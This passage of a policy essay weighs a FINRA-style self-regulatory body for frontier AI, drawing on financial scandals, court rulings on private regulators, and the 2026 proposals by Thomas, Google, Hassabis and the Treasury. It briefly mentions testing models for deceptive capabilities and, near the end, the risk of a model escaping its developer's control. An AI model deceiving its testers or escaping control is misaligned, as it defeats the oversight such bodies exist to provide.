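Avoiding those prices kept the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes lost at least $250 to the dealers, compared with $125 if the gap had been 12.5 cents.

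Soon after newspapers reported the findings, dealers in several leading stocks began using odd eighths. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to enforce its rules properly and for giving dealers too much influence. The NASD promised to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years and separated its regulatory arm from the market. Thomas adds that the scandal led the SEC to require more varied boards, with seats for the public.

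The reforms were sensible, but two academics, rather than the NASD or the SEC, had exposed the practice, using records of dealers' quotes. Outsiders would find this much harder in AI, where the equivalent records are test results held inside the companies.

The self-regulatory body and its public supervisor both failed to stop Bernard Madoff's fraud. Madoff had been chairman of Nasdaq, and he owned a brokerage firm that the NASD and then FINRA examined. He also took investors' money and sent them statements showing trades that never happened. When the fraud collapsed in December 2008, the statements showed about $65 billion that didn't exist.

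FINRA replied that it had no authority over investment advice, the part of Madoff's business where the fraud took place. The SEC did have that authority, and it had received detailed complaints since 1992 and looked into Madoff several times. Its inspector general found that staff never properly checked his trades with an outside party, a step that would have exposed him. FINRA later set up a whistleblower office.

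A second layer of supervision adds little if both layers rely on what the company says about itself, so an AI supervisor would need to run some tests of its own. It would also need to check for gaps in the SRO's remit. An SRO that examined only models that developers planned to sell would miss incidents like the one that began inside OpenAI in July 2026. Thomas's version of the remit includes models that developers use only internally.

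### The constitutional limit

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let a private body help regulate others only if a public authority stays in charge. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers, together with miners, set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld a different coal law, under which producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

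Courts have recently disagreed about how much control a public supervisor must have over a private regulator. In 2020 Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules on doping and safety under the FTC's supervision. At first the FTC could approve or reject the rules but not change them. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that this left the private body in charge, and within weeks Congress gave the FTC power to change the rules.

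In 2024 the same court accepted the new arrangement for writing rules but objected to the private body's enforcement powers. Other appeals courts upheld the law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the 2024 ruling and told the lower court to reconsider. The Supreme Court had just approved a private company's role in helping to run a telecommunications subsidy, because a federal agency made the final decisions. An AI law that copied the grid model, in which the supervisor can't edit standards, would probably carry more legal risk than one that copied the SEC's.

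FINRA's powers are in dispute too. It tried to expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, through an expedited process. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't do this before the SEC had reviewed the merits, because expulsion could put the firm out of business. The ruling was preliminary, and it let FINRA's proceeding continue. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues more broadly that FINRA itself is unconstitutional, which would also rule out an AI regulator modelled on it.

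The Alpine ruling matters for AI because a self-regulatory body may need to act quickly. Suppose the body discovers, two days before a release, that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. A federal agency would have to review the evidence in that time. If it didn't, either the model would go on sale or the body would block it without the public review that the court wanted.

The Cato Institute concludes that the government supervision needed to make an SRO constitutional weakens the reason for having one. Close supervision brings back the approvals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid, but without it a private body may exercise public power with too little accountability. The institute suggests fixed deadlines for agency review and rules on whether a developer may release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal. It would also leave severe decisions to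 a public agency. Private experts could test a model and recommend suspending it, but the agency would either issue the order itself or promptly review the private body's order before it took effect.

That division seems right for suspensions. It adds little delay if the agency already has staff who follow the tests, but a great deal if the agency has to start from nothing.

### Proposals for an AI body

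Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026. In June Google called for a federally overseen "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO). Walker's *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026) describes FARO as an industry-backed body that would set safety standards and verify voluntary, independent audits.

Hassabis followed in July with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in which he expects AI with all of a human being's cognitive abilities within a few years. Under his plan, developers would submit a model up to thirty days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective,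 a model "would be required to pass" them before deployment in the US market (quoted in SiliconANGLE). The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC (carried in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). The plan was meant to give more certainty to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had complained about improvised federal restrictions on their models. Banks worried about cyberattacks would also have had a say in the standards.

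The table compares the four proposals. Thomas published his fuller design at the end of July, partly because the others said little about enforcement.

| | Thomas's design | Google's paper | Hassabis's essay | Treasury plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for developers with a model trained on 10^26 or more operations | Frontier developers, with voluntary audits | Voluntary, then a condition of US release | Developers of top models |
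| Supervisor | New agency built from CAISI, in the Commerce Department | A federal agency | Federal government | SEC |
| Board | Independent majority, with industry seats filled by election | Independent and industry members | Independent experts, including open-source representatives | Not public |
| Funding | Charge on computing providers | Industry | Leading developers | Undecided |
| Rule approval | Supervisor approves every rule and can write its own | Body sets standards under federal oversight | Body writes tests with agencies and national laboratories | SEC's role undecided |
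| Enforcement | Body audits and imposes lighter sanctions, supervisor handles major ones | Audits before release | Failing the tests would eventually bar release | Tests undecided |
| Foreign models | Must comply, but foreign firms get no vote | Covered, with mutual recognition in the long run | Covered | Not public |

The SEC, Bessent's choice, has long experience of supervising SROs, but Thomas notes that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge cyber or biological threats. Congress could choose another agency for AI. Fortune (2026) describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to oversee such organisations, but FERC supervises one for the electricity grid and the FTC supervises one for horse racing.

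Thomas prefers to build the supervisor around CAISI, which already tests models for the government. The supervisor would set the membership threshold, because that determines who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules. The SRO's staff would audit developers from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. In a dispute, the two sides would first look for a remedy, and a contested decision could go to the board, then the supervisor, then a federal court.

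Foreign developers are harder to regulate. Thomas would forbid cloud companies and resellers to offer a foreign model until the SRO had certified it. If a foreign developer publishes its model's weights, anyone can run the model, and the developer has little reason to cooperate. American companies that deploy such a model would have to pay for testing or choose one from a public register of models that had passed. They would also have to declare that they hadn't weakened the model's safeguards. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still download an unapproved model, but he expects the rules to cover most business use.

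None of these bodies existed by December 2026, although Hassabis had hoped to have one working by the end of the year. The administration circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September the White House chose its voluntary accord instead. The follow-up steps that CNA reported in December apply to each company separately and do not create a common body.

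Congress may now be the more likely route. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but that the form of any AI legislation is unclear. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren said the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive showed why Congress had to pass laws. Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

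Some alternatives to a supervised SRO involve no industry body. In the summer Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block a model immediately, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic later drafted a more cautious bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review developers, but the department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department could ask only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than fifty deaths or serious injuries.

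An SRO could start without new legislation. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would protect them from antitrust claims. The government could then buy only from developers that followed the agreed standards. Membership would be voluntary, so a developer with few government customers could stay out.

### Capture by a dozen members

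The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* supports a FINRA-style body for AI but treats capture as a serious worry, because such a body might start with only a handful of members, while FINRA has more than 3,200. FINRA's budget of about $1.3 billion averages roughly $400,000 per member firm. If twelve AI developers shared a budget of $240 million equally, each would pay $20 million, and a developer that withheld its fee would cut the body's income by a twelfth.

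Thomas replies that the money should come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, with minimum and maximum rates set by statute. No developer could then threaten to stop paying. This answers much of the worry about funding, but not all of it, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon both sell computing power and develop models.

The board needs protection too. FINRA currently has twelve public governors and ten from the industry. Thomas wants a similar independent majority, long terms, and a rule that only the board can remove its members. All the developers would elect the industry governors, so no company would be guaranteed a seat.

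However, Thomas's method of choosing independent governors would give the industry a veto. Each candidate would need a majority of the industry governors as well as a majority of the independent ones, so with five industry governors, three could block any candidate they considered too strict. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but the industry can respect governors without having a veto over their selection. It would be safer to let the industry comment on candidates and leave the vote to the independent governors.

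Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the way banks paid agencies to rate their mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Many of the top-rated investments later failed. Nguyen and colleagues also warn of "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest and the board moves away from the public's priorities.

The comparison is only partly fair, because a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another agency, whereas an AI developer would have only one SRO. But members can influence an SRO without leaving it, as the Nasdaq dealers did.

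To reduce the danger, Nguyen and colleagues would split the work. Funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested", the industry would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would do the evaluations. Developers would have to commit money and model access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. This is a better safeguard than board seats alone, but it depends on finding the outside funders.

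Staff could also be too friendly to the industry. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, which an SRO could pay but a government agency normally couldn't. He would borrow staff from developers to help draft rules. Permanent staff would do the audits, which reduces the risk of bias, but they may still hope for jobs at the developers, as California's auditors may. Nguyen and colleagues want conflict-of-interest rules and a separate career path for evaluators.

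High pay at the SRO also shifts the shortage of expertise to the supervisor. Its staff would still earn government salaries, and they would have to judge the work of much better-paid specialists.

Concerns about capture have good answers. A dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000, so a fraud like Madoff's would be harder to hide. Developers also want regulators to examine their rivals, since a rule may cost one company much more than another. Thomas adds that lobbying already gives the companies great influence, mostly out of public view, while an SRO would have to propose its rules openly.

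That last reply is persuasive only if the public can see enough to object. Some test results will be too dangerous to publish, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every leading model would be a major target for spies. They suggest unclassified ratings for the public, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for a small group with security clearance. Outsiders would still have to accept much of the evidence without seeing it.

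### A supervisor the president controls

A captured SRO is less dangerous if its supervisor is willing to overrule it. But according to Thomas, the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter allows the president to remove the heads of independent agencies at will. A president could therefore press the supervisor to be lenient towards a favoured developer, or to punish one that had criticised him. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) calls for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator controlled by the White House.

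Thomas thinks this is an argument for an SRO, because the president couldn't dismiss its board. He would also limit the subjects on which the supervisor could edit rules, and require the supervisor to give reasons that a court could review.

His answer works better against interference than against neglect. If a president tried to use the rules against one company, the board could resist and a court could step in. But if the president told the supervisor to leave the industry alone, the board would have little to fear from doing the minimum. As the economic models of self-regulation predict, an industry body tends to be only as strict as the government makes it. Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves, so the threat of a stricter federal rule might not worry them much now.

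Congress could let states sue if neither the SRO nor the supervisor acted on a serious breach, or require the supervisor to publish its reasons whenever it declined to act. Either measure would make neglect harder to hide, though states differ in how willing they are to sue.

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator industry funding, high salaries and faster procedures, which would make an SRO unnecessary. He argues that in practice Congress gives those features to SROs. Some regulators do have some of them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets its money from the banks and sets its own pay scale. But its examiners earn far less than $1 million, and the president can remove its head.

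### The lesson of financial crises

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, published by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) argues that self-regulatory organisations (SROs) could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries about a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

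The 2008 crisis supports him. From 2004, the five largest American investment banks could volunteer for SEC supervision of their whole business. By the end of September 2008, one had gone bankrupt, two had agreed to sell themselves, and the other two had become bank holding companies. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and said that "voluntary regulation does not work".

The other problem was that no one regulating brokers could see the whole financial system. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on mortgage investments, and in September 2008 it needed an emergency government loan of $85 billion. FINRA's rules for brokers didn't cover that business. A similar gap could appear in AI if thousands of hospitals and banks came to depend on one model. That model's developer might pass every safety test, yet a single fault could still threaten all those customers at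 once.

Thomas's design avoids the weakness of the SEC's voluntary programme because developers would have to join. He and Steele may hold similar views on the wider problem. Thomas wants an SRO for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and doesn't expect it to deal with job losses or copyright. Other regulators could remain responsible for hospitals and banks.

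The main disagreement may be about what the industry gets in return. Thomas thinks an SRO could pass Congress because supporters of innovation want to override state AI laws and supporters of safety want binding federal rules. If Congress overrode only state rules on the risks the SRO covered, much of the wider framework would survive. If it overrode state AI law generally, an SRO with a narrow remit would replace much broader protection, the outcome Steele warns against. In a related complaint about Google's paper, Tech Policy Press says the company is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

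### Competing private regulators

Another approach is to have several private regulators. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the results it wants and licenses private firms to achieve them. Each developer must hire one of these firms, which compete to find better or cheaper methods. The government can withdraw the licence of a firm that performs badly.

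Competition between regulators could produce better tests, and a mistake by one regulator wouldn't affect the whole industry. But developers may choose the most lenient one. Suppose one regulator charges $5 million and tests each model for twenty days, while another charges $3 million and tests for five. If no catastrophe happens in the next three years, both can claim success, and developers will prefer the cheaper one. The government can't tell from the results which regulator is taking too much risk.

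The public supervisor could run its own tests, but Thomas objects that this would duplicate the private regulators' work. The comparison with credit ratings also applies fully here, because developers could choose their private regulator, as banks could choose their rating agency before 2008.

A variant would protect developers from lawsuits if they joined a licensed private regulator, but all members would lose that protection if the regulator lost its licence because of one member's failure. Members would then have a reason to watch one another. But Thomas notes that this incentive is weaker in a body with few members, and that requiring a minimum size would bring the design close to an SRO. California's SB 813 originally offered similar legal protection, but the legislature later removed it.

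The Cato Institute proposes a compromise: each specialised body would answer to an agency that knows its subject. A body for cyber risks could answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them. This would reduce the temptation to choose a lenient regulator, if a model with both kinds of dangerous ability had to pass both sets of tests. However, developers would have to deal with several supervisors before each release. Some risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control, also don't belong to any one of those agencies.
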